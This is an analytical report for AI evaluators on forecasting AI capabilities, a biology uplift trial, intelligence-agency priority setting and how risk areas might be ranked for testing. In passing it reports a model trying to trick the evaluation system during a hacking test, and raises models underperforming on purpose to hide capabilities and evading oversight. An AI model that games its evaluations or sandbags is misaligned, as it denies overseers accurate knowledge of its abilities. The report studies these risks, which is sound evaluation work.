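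The forecast that 27% of AI users would succeed was far too high. If each had had a 27% chance, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. The forecasters also expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate. A rough 95% interval around the observed gap runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, which excludes the forecast 15.

The trial doesn't rule out the forecasters' view of AI's proportional effect. An increase from 12% to 27% multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

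Other measurements suggest that the models helped somewhat, despite the headline result. In the cell task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and AI users did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models enabled people with limited training in biology to perform computer-based biology tasks at or above expert level.

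After the trial, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 didn't change their estimates.

The first of those figures is odd, because experts in the earlier study had said that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by the time Active Site approached FRI about this survey in August 2025, but the new group still gave 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The respondents were different people, and some may not have heard about the test. Even so, the difference suggests that estimates of the form "if X happens, the risk will be Y" are a poor guide to what people will think when X happens.

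### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Forecasters often underestimated AI test scores and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, but there is little evidence for this pattern. The overestimate comes from a single trial. The underestimates come from seven benchmark results (the tournament's four, Cybench, OSWorld and the virology test), which aren't independent because the same few years of rapid progress produced them all. On the other three benchmarks, the forecasts were about right or too high.

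The pattern also doesn't extend to real-world effects in general. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so customers evidently found the models more useful than forecasters expected.

Forecasts of uplift in biology turned out too high when somebody measured it in a laboratory. Epoch AI thinks forecasters also underestimated it, citing OpenAI's CBRN rating and FRI's first study, but that seems like a misreading. Forecasters in FRI's study underestimated a test score, and the rating is OpenAI's judgement about its own model.

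One explanation is that the benchmark forecasts were about future models, while the laboratory forecasts were about existing ones. Underestimating the speed of progress would make forecasts about future models too low, but wouldn't affect forecasts about existing ones. If this is right, forecasts about a repeat of the trial could well be too low. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, which would be very little improvement.

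Trend data probably matters too. Benchmarks come with past scores, but nobody had run a laboratory trial of this size before. That would explain why the laboratory forecasts were less accurate, but not why they were too high. The revenue forecast was also wrong, even though respondents had past figures. Many assumed revenue would keep growing two or three times a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

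A lack of practical skill may explain some of the participants' trouble, but some of it came from the models' advice. The *o1 System Card* had argued that models couldn't enable non-experts to create biological threats because they can't replace hands-on laboratory skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits that argument, since a video can show what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on skills people learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA involves more planning on paper, and the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents for it.

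More than half of the error arose because the forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, with or without a model. If they had known the true internet-only rate of 6.6% and still predicted a 2.25-fold improvement with AI, they would have forecast about 15% for AI users instead of 27%.

The form of the question probably contributed. Success in the trial required all three tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, a 27% chance of finishing all three would mean a 65% chance at each one, and 5.2% would mean about 37%. A forecaster who thinks about a single task will therefore guess too high on the trial, because a moderate overestimate for each task becomes a fivefold error for all three. Benchmark questions can lead to the opposite error because they are about the best score by any model. If ten developers each independently had a 10% chance of reaching some score, there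 would be a 65% chance that at least one did, so a forecaster who thinks about a typical developer will guess too low. This explanation covers both errors, but nobody has tested it.

Developers' incentives explain less. Respondents may have lowered their Cybench forecast because they expected developers to hide hacking scores. But that expectation should also have lowered their forecast for OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, which they gave a 60% chance of rising. It doesn't apply to the laboratory trial, which an outside nonprofit ran. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which could raise scores faster than usefulness. But the one benchmark forecasters overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, which is probably the one developers target most.

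The forecasting error in the laboratory study may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Separating these explanations would require forecasts for several more uplift trials, preferably including some outside biology.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent forecasts have repeated the first error. FRI now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a human expert. When the round opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end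 of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

Even people with excellent records have had this trouble. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year models would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she now expected more than 100. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

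Cotra had started from the trend, and had even added something to it. The difficulty is that a trend depends on which stretch of data one uses. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}.$$

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster shortened his estimate of the doubling time $d$ from 5.5 months to 4. Starting at five hours, a year of growth gives 23 hours with the old value and 40 with the new one. Forecasters who extend the trend with the same formula can therefore get answers that differ by almost a factor of two within a year.

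FRI's panel has also shown how much the wording of a question matters. In an early question, FRI asked panellists to predict what the panel would later conclude about the pace of AI progress, and at first reported the answers as direct forecasts of that pace. It revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers objected. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also argues that the slowest scenario may have assumed more progress than panellists would have predicted in answer to an open-ended question.

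### Order, timing or neither

An evaluator deciding which test to build next most needs forecasts of the order in which capabilities will arrive. The 2025 survey allows a small check of such forecasts, because four of its benchmarks have percentage scores, which makes six pairs to compare. The forecasts put five of the six pairs in the right order. However, the scores at the start of the survey were already in the same order as the forecasts, so copying that ranking would have done equally well.

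Ranking the benchmarks by expected gain is a harder test, because the current scores don't give the answer away.

| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 38 points | 39 points |
| OSWorld | 36 points | 48 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 points | 26 points |
| Cybench | 27 points | 47 points |

Respondents put only three of the six pairs of benchmarks in the right order, the number expected from guessing. They thought hacking would improve least, but it came within about a point of improving most. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that forecasters can't predict which capabilities will improve more, but these results give no evidence that they can.

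Respondents seemed to do better on the risk ratings. They thought autonomy most likely to rise, then cybersecurity, then CBRN, and OpenAI raised them in that order, but a random ordering of three items would match one time in six. CBRN was also already at medium, so its 30% was the chance of reaching a higher level, which respondents weren't asked about for cybersecurity. An evaluator who concluded from the table that CBRN should come last would have been misled, because it started the year one level above cybersecurity, which only caught up in February.

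In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower. This is some reason to test hacking early. But most evaluators care about events far more severe than one with 50 deaths, and the ranking might be quite different for events with 100,000 deaths.

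Timing forecasts have been poor, and most have predicted dates that were too late. When a forecast concerns a test score, an evaluator should probably treat the median date as late and shouldn't ignore outcomes that forecasters consider unlikely. Suppose that building a test now would take three person-weeks, and that needing it and not having it would do as much harm as losing 20. Building now makes sense if the chance of needing the test soon is above 3/20, or 15%, so a forecast of 10% would be a reason to wait. Tripling the odds, which is roughly the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, raises 10% to 25%, which would be a reason to build. The size of that correction is based on a handful of related cases, so it shouldn't be taken as a rule. For forecasts of practical help to novices, one trial isn't enough evidence to justify a correction in either direction.

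Forecasts can also help show which test results would matter. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of AI users completed the core tasks, against 5% of the others. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the estimate had barely changed, that would have been a reason to spend the money on a different test. The virology estimates are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, but the exercise costs little compared with an eight-week trial.

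Forecasts are becoming even easier to get because AI systems have become good forecasters. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on general questions, though its human forecasts date from 2024. In a newer comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

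Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An evaluator can now ask an AI system for a new forecast whenever a model comes out, which would help with estimates that become outdated as quickly as the 30% for CBRN did. Alexander's first open question is whether AI systems can also handle conditional forecasts, such as how much the risk would rise if a model passed a given test. Evaluators need these forecasts most, and people haven't been very good at making them.

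## Lessons from how intelligence agencies set priorities

Forecasters have been poor at predicting which AI capability will improve most, so an evaluator needs a way to assign staff that still works when the forecast is wrong. Intelligence agencies have had a similar problem for decades. They follow far more subjects than they can study closely, and a country that hardly anyone was watching can suddenly become urgent. Intelligence officers use *tasking* to mean assigning collectors (the people and machines that gather information) and analysts to questions in order of priority.

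### From a wish list to an order of work

Policymakers begin the process by telling the agencies' coordinating body what they need to know. Abdalla and Davies (2021), in *Intelligence, Policy, and the Mandate*, stress that these needs must be specific. "Russia" is too broad a request, because Russian politics, armed forces and hacking are separate subjects that deserve different priorities. Even a question about one new Russian tank soon becomes a dozen questions about its armour, sensors, spare parts and so on.

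The coordinating body removes duplicate requests and those that nobody could meet. The most senior intelligence official adjusts the remaining requests and sends recommendations to cabinet-level officials, who decide the final list. Each item is then ranked by its importance to national security and foreign policy.

The top-ranked subjects get the largest share of money and staff. The priority list also gives one agency the authority to lead on a subject and others a reason to lend it people. Risky operations need approval from senior officials, who grant it more readily for urgent subjects. For example, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the White House was reluctant to approve high-altitude flights over Cuba. Once the missile crisis began in October 1962, it readily approved low-level flights that were far more dangerous.

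A subject near the bottom of the list therefore tends to lack money, people and permission. Money is especially slow to reallocate because American agencies can have up to eight annual budgets in use or in preparation at once.

### Tiers, global coverage and the current framework

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies could manage without a very good list of priorities because most of their effort went to the Soviet Union. After 1991 they had smaller budgets and a wider range of subjects to cover. In March 1995 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 35, which sorted intelligence needs into tiers from 0 to 4.

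The directive is classified, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit, has pieced together its main contents from published reports. According to FAS's *PDD-35 Intelligence Requirements*, Tier 0 was for warning and crisis management. Hostile countries came just below it, followed by threats that cross borders, such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. Tier 4 was for countries of virtually no interest to the United States. The directive also named targets on which the agencies would not collect at all.

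Problems appeared within a year. *IC21*, a 1996 study by the staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, found agencies rushing to work on the top tiers, even when they were better equipped for subjects lower down. Each tended to assume that "someone else", such as the State Department, was monitoring the rest, but the State Department was also shrinking. The staff feared a repeat of Rwanda or Somalia, which had little or no intelligence coverage when they suddenly became top priorities.

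Tier 0, the top tier, also filled up. It was meant for short crises, but long conflicts were added and stayed there, according to Abdalla and Davies. The directive called for regular reviews, and changes needed the president's approval, but Clinton was soon occupied with other things. Subjects that no longer mattered remained on the list, while new ones stayed near the bottom.

In October 1996 the government added "global coverage" to the framework, a commitment to keep some watch on countries and issues outside the top priorities. *Keeping Watch on the World* (Kringen, 2015) quotes George Tenet, then the acting intelligence chief, promising Congress that this would include "a capacity to surge during crises". Kringen adds that nobody has publicly defined what the coverage should achieve, so it is hard to tell whether the agencies have succeeded.

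President George W. Bush replaced the tiers with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework in February 2003. It contained a matrix linking issues to particular places or organisations, according to the National Security Agency's *NIPF--What Is It and What Does It MEAN for Intelligence Community Priorities* (2003), written for the agency's staff. A matrix can rank Indian nuclear weapons differently from Indian farming, which a plain list of countries can't do.

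The framework is still in use. Its latest public directive dates from January 2021, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*. Under that directive, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the president and the national security adviser choose the top priorities. Cabinet members and agency heads propose others, and a senior expert on each topic settles competing proposals. Only the Director of National Intelligence can change a priority, but the director can do so at any time if something new comes up. (The director's office was itself being reorganised in October 2026 to restore its traditional job of coordinating 18 agencies, according to Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*.)

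### Do failures cluster at the bottom?

The political scientist Richard Betts has suggested that priority lists almost predict failure, because whatever is at the bottom is most likely to go wrong. Abdalla and Davies, who report this, add that official reviews have repeatedly found a low priority behind the failure they were investigating. Kringen, a former head of analysis at the CIA, likewise thinks surprise is more likely where agencies have put fewer resources. His reasons are that fewer kinds of collection provide fewer samples of what is going on in a country, and that a small group of analysts is more likely to stick to an old view because few colleagues challenge it.

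The classic example is the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina invaded on 2 April 1982. The war that followed killed about 900 people. In January 1983, a committee under Lord Franks reported on the British government's conduct. Argentina had been a low priority, so Britain had no coverage of military movements inside the country and no satellite photographs of the Argentine forces. The defence attaché in Buenos Aires told the committee that his section had neither the remit nor the capacity to collect such details. When Argentina invaded, the last full intelligence assessment of the threat was nine months old.

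However, the Franks committee didn't conclude that a higher priority would have given Britain warning. It thought the order to invade had probably come no earlier than 31 March, so the government could not have known about it much sooner. Historians have since dated the decision to 26 March, after some months of planning. Better coverage might have picked up the planning, but that would have been much weaker evidence of a coming invasion than an order.

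The committee was more critical of how analysts used the information they had. In early 1982 the Argentine press was campaigning loudly about the islands. The committee doubted that the analysts had appreciated the weight of this campaign, and thought they may have relied too much on secret reports, which were more reassuring.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 fit the theory less well. They surprised the US government, although the 1995 directive had raised the priority of nuclear proliferation, among other subjects. India itself probably didn't rank high, since a friendly democracy doesn't match any published description of the top tiers for countries.

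David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the CIA and summarised his findings at a press conference that June. He said that preparations for the tests had been hard to detect. India had reason to hide them well, because American officials had confronted it in 1995 with evidence of earlier preparations. But his main criticism was that officials had assumed India's new governing party would treat its election promises as loosely as Western politicians often do. The party was serious when it said in its manifesto that it would exercise the option of acquiring nuclear weapons.

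The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a mixed case too. Abdalla and Davies point out that Afghanistan was a Tier 3 country the day before, and that the American military hadn't ordered a new map of it for four years. They blame the lack of regular reviews. But terrorism was near the top of the same list, so this looks more like a failure to act on a priority than a failure to set one. Tenet told his senior staff in a December 1998 memo that they were at war with Osama bin Laden and that he wanted no people or resources spared, but the 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little effect.

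Some failures involved the highest priorities. A presidential commission investigated the false American belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Collection*, a chapter of its 2005 report, the commission found that the agencies had gathered far too little on many of the issues "we care about most". A high rank brings more resources, but Kringen acknowledges that these don't always bring more insight.

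### A surprise doesn't prove the ranking wrong

Even if most surprises do come from the bottom of the list, that is what a good list should produce. Suppose an agency follows 50 subjects, each with a 10% chance of a crisis in any year. A missed crisis costs 160 on each of ten subjects and 10 on each of the other 40. Every unit of effort on a subject halves the chance of missing a crisis there, so the expected loss is

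$$\sum_i p_i H_i \, 2^{-x_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of a crisis, $H_i$ is the cost of missing it and $x_i$ is the effort. The agency has 40 units. The loss is lowest when all of them go to the ten costly subjects.

| Division of effort | Surprises a year on costly subjects | Surprises a year on the others | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 units on each costly subject, none on the others | 0.06 | 4.0 | 50 |
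| 0.8 units on every subject | 0.57 | 2.3 | 115 |

With the best division of effort, about 98% of surprises come from the bottom of the list. An inquiry into any of them would find that the subject had been neglected, and might well recommend giving it more attention. But spreading the effort evenly would more than double the loss, even though it would reduce the number of surprises by almost a third.

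Inquiries also draw on a biased sample. Governments investigate neglected countries where a crisis broke out, but not the dozens that stayed quiet, where neglect saved money. To show that a ranking was wrong, an inquiry would need evidence, available at the time, that a crisis was more likely or would be worse than the ranking implied. Franks and Jeremiah both found public evidence of that kind.

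Correcting an error might not help much either. If a missed crisis on any of the 40 minor subjects actually caused a loss of 40 instead of 10, the original division of effort would lose 170 a year. The best division for the true losses would only reduce that to about 152, because there still isn't enough effort to cover every subject well. In this example, doubling the effect of each unit of effort would reduce losses far more than a perfect ranking would.

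### What an evaluator can borrow

The example gives no effort to the minor subjects, but that result depends on the first unit of effort being no more productive than the fourth. A first look often takes unusually little effort. Suppose a quick look takes a quarter of a unit and halves the chance of missing a crisis on a minor subject. Giving all 40 a quick look takes ten units, one from each major subject, and reduces the expected loss from 50 to 40. This is a good argument for giving every subject a minimum level of attention, as long as that minimum takes little effort.

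The House committee's staff proposed assigning basic coverage of each minor country and issue to a specific part of the intelligence community, so that nobody could assume someone else was doing it. They also suggested broad, shallow coverage for everyday work and narrow, deep coverage for crises. The six-person team's plan is already similar, with question sets for most threats and agent tasks for one. But the plan relies on other teams for three threats, and those teams' published tests of the last model don't commit them to testing the next one, so the six-person team should ask whether they will.

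An agency needs surge capacity for subjects it covers only minimally. Kringen quotes the 1996 study's definition of surge capacity, which includes moving resources quickly, bringing in outside help and making collection more flexible. Surge capacity is efficient because many subjects can share one reserve. If each of ten threats has an independent 5% chance of becoming urgent during an evaluation, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, but only a 9% chance that two or more will. A reserve big enough for one threat is therefore enough 91% of the time.

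Sharing works less well if the staff can't do each other's jobs; a good hacker, for example, is not much help with a virology question. One new model could also make several threats urgent at once. Kringen recommends identifying outside experts on neglected subjects and starting to work with them before a crisis, and running tabletop exercises to see whether the agencies could respond. An evaluator could spend an afternoon on an exercise in which a model due for release that week turns out to be good at designing toxins, and check whether its staff could reach a chemist in time.

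Surging is also a poor substitute for early warning. Abdalla and Davies count the rapid evacuation of American citizens from Rwanda in 1994 as a success for an emergency change of priorities. But the surge helped with a narrow task after the killing had started, in a genocide that killed at least half a million people. The House staff used Rwanda as their example of the danger of neglect.

Cheap sources can show where to use expensive ones. Kringen describes newspapers, broadcasts and social media as the main source for global coverage, partly for this reason. For an evaluator, the equivalents include developers' misuse reports, hacking forums and published benchmark scores. Cheap sources have predictable gaps. Research on disease outbreaks cited by Kringen found that news coverage fell at weekends and that reports of one disease could crowd out another. Governments also plant false stories.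 The House committee's staff warned that open sources are often poor in the same countries that agencies neglect. Public AI benchmarks are similarly poor at measuring whether models can evade human oversight. A lack of reports from a cheap source may therefore mean only that nobody looked.

Anyone who keeps a list of priorities needs to remove old tasks, which is hard because somebody wanted each one there. By 2001 the National Security Agency had 1,500 formal requirements and 20,000 "essential elements of information" to supply, according to figures Abdalla and Davies cite from the political scientist Amy Zegart. They add that new requirements rarely come with extra resources or cuts elsewhere. An evaluator that starts with ten threats and adds three a year without removing any will have 19 after three years.

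The current American directive sensibly asks the officials who recommend new priorities to recommend "areas for de-emphasis" as well. An evaluator could likewise require anyone who proposes testing for a new threat to name an existing test to drop or shorten. Dropped threats can stay on a list that somebody reads twice a year, so removal doesn't have to be permanent.

Finally, an evaluator should check where its time goes. Kringen writes that the allocation of American intelligence resources only imperfectly matches official priorities. The House committee's staff identified one reason in 1996: managers of collection programmes had more power over budgets than the people responsible for each subject, so money tended to go to existing systems instead of unanswered questions. An evaluator that has built an expensive cyber range will be similarly tempted to keep spending on it instead of on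 questions it hasn't answered.

The current framework makes checking easier by using the same codes for priorities, collection requirements and programmes of analysis, and the director reports to the president each year on how well the agencies have responded. A small team could get most of the benefit by labelling the hours on its timesheets by threat. The hours shouldn't match the ranks exactly, since a serious threat may be quick to test or may already have a safeguard. But if the top threat got only 5% of the time, someone should be able to explain why.

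### Warning indicators

Agencies also need a way to decide when a neglected subject should move up. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst for the American government, described one method in her 2002 handbook, *Anticipating Surprise*. Before any crisis, analysts list the steps an adversary would probably take to prepare for war, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel and medical supplies to the border, and then watch for them. Each item on the list is called a *warning indicator*.

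Grabo didn't think analysts could get a warning just by counting indicators, because some are much more informative than others. Armies move tanks for exercises all the time, whereas some preparations hardly ever happen unless a war is coming. The value of an indicator depends on how much more often it appears before a real threat than at other times:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the sign if the threat is real}}{\text{chance of the sign if it isn't}}.$$

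Suppose a threat has a 2% chance of becoming serious this year. A sign that appears in 60% of real cases and 3% of others raises the chance to 29%. A sign that appears in 90% of real cases and 45% of others raises it only to about 4%, even though it misses fewer real threats. If building a test is worthwhile above a 15% chance, as in the earlier example of a test that takes three person-weeks, only the first sign justifies building it.

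Nobody has measured these rates for AI threats, so an evaluator would have to guess them. The guesses are still useful for discarding weak indicators. Worry on social media would probably fail, since people there worry about most possible threats. The plan to reconsider mirror-image cells when a laboratory builds one of the missing parts uses a good indicator, because the threat can't become real without that step. A precursor capability is another kind of indicator, which an evaluator finds by testing the model.

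The response to an indicator should start small, because some alarms will be false. If there are ten threats with three indicators each, and each indicator has a 3% chance of a false alarm every quarter, there will be about one false alarm a quarter. At that rate, it is reasonable to spend half a person-week on a question set after each alarm, as a screen before any test that takes more work.

As with test results, it helps to agree in advance on how to respond to new information about a threat. Abdalla and Davies describe "deaf captain syndrome", in which leaders dismiss information that conflicts with their views, and think it is especially likely to delay action on low-priority subjects. For each neglected threat, an evaluator could write down what would move it up the list, who checks for it and how often, and what the team will then do. Each promotion should have an end date, so that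 the top of the list doesn't fill up as Tier 0 did. In the American system, an emergency priority is supposed to be added to the existing ones for a limited time, then either become permanent after a review or lapse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An evaluator can repeat a failed test more easily than a spy agency can repeat a missed observation. If clouds block a satellite's view of a test site, the agency can't go back and photograph that day again. An evaluator can rerun a test with better prompts as long as it still has access to the model, and can do so indefinitely if the model's weights are available to download. A shallow first test is therefore less risky, because the evaluator can often correct a mistake within days.

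Evaluators can also question the system directly, asking a thousand versions of the same question and comparing the answers, which British analysts could not do with the Argentine junta. But a model may underperform on purpose to conceal a capability, much as India concealed its preparations, so direct questioning doesn't guarantee honest answers.

Intelligence agencies mostly collect information without asking their targets, but an outside evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer's agreement. American policy on Iran in the 1970s shows how needing a target's cooperation can distort priorities. Washington needed the Shah's help against the Soviet Union, and went along with his wish that Americans stay out of Iran's domestic affairs. According to Abdalla and Davies, this kept Iran artificially low on the list of intelligence priorities for years, despite warnings from the agencies.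 Approval for more intelligence work came only two months before the Shah fell.

The low priority probably wasn't the only problem, since the CIA judged in August 1978 that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation. Still, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar incentive, and may avoid subjects the developer finds awkward, perhaps without deciding to. One precaution is to rank the threats before asking for access, and to record any threat that moved down the list because the developer refused. Otherwise a later reader could mistake a refusal for a judgement that the threat was minor.

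Evaluators' customers are also harder to identify. American intelligence agencies have a president who can settle disputes about priorities. An AI evaluator may be working for a developer, a government and the public at once, and none of them may have said what they need to know. Even presidents and cabinet members have trouble saying what they need. The House committee's staff found that policymakers often don't know what information they want until they need it, and that they concentrate on immediate problems.

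The staff addressed this by asking how a policymaker would use the answer. An official worried about weapons proliferation might want to intercept a shipment, impose sanctions or just follow a country's arms industry, and each aim calls for different collection. Similarly, an AI developer deciding whether to add a filter needs to know whether the model crosses a threshold. A health ministry deciding whether to tighten the rules on selling synthetic DNA needs to know which step of an attack models make easier, and might not care which company's model is responsible. An evaluator that asks both how they would use the results may find that they want different tests of the same threat.

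Another difference is that governments keep their intelligence priorities secret because an adversary could exploit them. The 2021 directive requires officials to consider that risk. It also provides for a version of the priorities that the United States can share with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. FAS's *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* identifies this provision as new. Evaluators could likewise exchange their full lists privately, to learn which threats all of them had ranked lowest, and publish less detailed lists.

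AI evaluators shouldn't copy the intelligence agencies' bureaucracy. In 1975 an official commission called the requirements process the most over-bureaucratised part of intelligence management, and in the 1950s reviewers compared the National Security Agency's list to the Washington telephone directory. An evaluator tracking ten threats can fit its priorities, indicators and end dates on one page and revise them in a morning.

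## What each method would have chosen in December 2024

In December 2024, a one-page list of threats could have had as few as four entries, because OpenAI rated its models in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. If question sets, agent tasks and red teaming together take 5.5 person-weeks per area, as assumed earlier, an evaluator with 12 person-weeks for its next round of tests could test two areas in depth and have one person-week left.

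The main public evidence was the system card for o1, which OpenAI (2024) published on 5 December. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN and persuasion, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. According to The Decoder, the CBRN rating was only Medium because o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats but couldn't enable non-experts to create them. AI Digest's survey about 2025 was also open. It closed on 20 January, so its final medians weren't available in December, but they are a reasonable stand-in for what interested people believed then.

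Nobody seems to have compared the methods at the time, so the orders below are reconstructions.

### The order under each method

An evaluator who sorted the areas by the survey's probabilities would have chosen autonomy (65%) and cybersecurity (60%), ahead of persuasion (40%) and CBRN (30%). Respondents had decent reasons for those numbers. They expected fast progress in coding and computer use, which matter for both autonomy and hacking. Epoch AI reports that many also doubted a model could develop a truly novel biological threat.

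But the first two percentages are for a rise from Low to Medium, and the other two are for a rise from Medium to High. A careful reader could have corrected for this in December 2024. To match CBRN's 30% chance of reaching High in 2025, autonomy would have needed a 46% chance of rising to High after reaching Medium, since $0.65 \times 0.46 \approx 0.30$. Cybersecurity would have needed 50%. A second rise within the year was probably less likely than either figure, so ranking the capabilities by their chance of reaching High puts persuasion first and CBRN second, with autonomy and cybersecurity behind them.

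Ranking by expected harm also moves CBRN up. Even with the uncorrected probabilities, CBRN comes first if its harm would be more than 2.2 times that of autonomy, which is a low threshold for a category that includes engineered pandemics. If we assume, purely for illustration, that CBRN's harm is ten times that of each other area, its expected harm is 4.6 times that of autonomy. With estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten, that lead gives about a 78% chance that CBRN belongs first. The other three areas are too close together to rank this way. Cybersecurity is a reasonable second choice, because criminals could use better hacking tools immediately, whereas Medium autonomy would do little damage by itself.

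Under the value-of-information method, the relevant decision was whether OpenAI could release a model. OpenAI's rules at the time, restated in its o3-mini system card, allowed it to release a model rated Medium or lower after safeguards, but not one rated High. Showing that cybersecurity had risen from Low to Medium would therefore not have changed a release decision. Only CBRN and persuasion were one level below High, the rating that would have blocked release.

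CBRN comes before persuasion because a developer could build a useful safeguard for it, such as a filter for a narrow set of dangerous biology questions. A filter for persuasion is harder to imagine, because people ask for persuasive writing all the time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was using its stronger biology safeguards yet, so a test could still have affected how soon they finished them. If a cheap filter had been ready, it might have been best to switch it on without waiting for a test. For tests that would be reused on later models, cybersecurity is a better second choice than persuasion, because models' hacking skills were improving quickly and realistic cyber ranges take a long time to build.

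A horizon scan would have added entries to the list without ranking them. One signal was The Decoder's report that an o1 model had tried to trick the evaluation system during a hacking test. Someone doing the scan might have listed this as "models that break the rules of their own tests". Another candidate was emotional dependence on chatbots, which none of the four areas covered.

Tasking rules don't supply an order either, but they would have changed how the evaluator used the order. The evaluator would have used the remaining person-week to run short tests of the two areas that weren't selected. It would also have written down what would raise each area's priority, such as a developer announcing that it expected to cross a threshold soon.

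| Method | Areas to test in depth |
| --- | --- |
| Survey probabilities as given | Autonomy, cybersecurity |
| Survey probabilities, with High as the bar for all | Persuasion, CBRN |
| Expected harm | CBRN, cybersecurity |
| Value of information, next release only | CBRN, persuasion |
| Value of information, later models included | CBRN, cybersecurity |
| Horizon scanning | No order, but more candidates |
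| Tasking rules | Any two, plus short tests of the others |

### Biology: safeguards before proof

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes this as the company's first deployment under the standard. The standard includes filters that check conversations in real time for a narrow class of CBRN material, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

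Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections. Its policy requires the higher standard if the company can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and Anthropic wanted to practise using the protections before they became necessary. It also said it might remove or adjust them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

Accounts differ on which OpenAI model came next. According to Epoch AI, it was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, that met the survey's definition of High. But OpenAI had already been treating its models as High in biology for months. It started with ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, and Fortune (2025). GPT-5 came after ChatGPT agent, since OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that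 it was treating the model "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

Epoch AI and OpenAI disagree partly because Epoch AI was judging whether a model had the capability, while OpenAI was deciding which safeguards to use. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said the same about GPT-5.

The test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed:

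- On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%.
- On 350 virology questions it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model that was no better than o3 would get at least four about one time in twenty.
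- Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. They thought it could speed up people with laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could cost a semi-experienced attacker months.

OpenAI argued for the High rating on the grounds that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several improvements that looked minor individually could together take a model across it. This is a sensible response to small steps, but it means the date of the rating is only the date OpenAI made its decision. Nobody knows whether the capability itself arrived that year or, if it did, when.

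OpenAI later became more confident. In November 2026 it wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither model reached Critical, the level above.

### Cybersecurity: later to High, first to Critical

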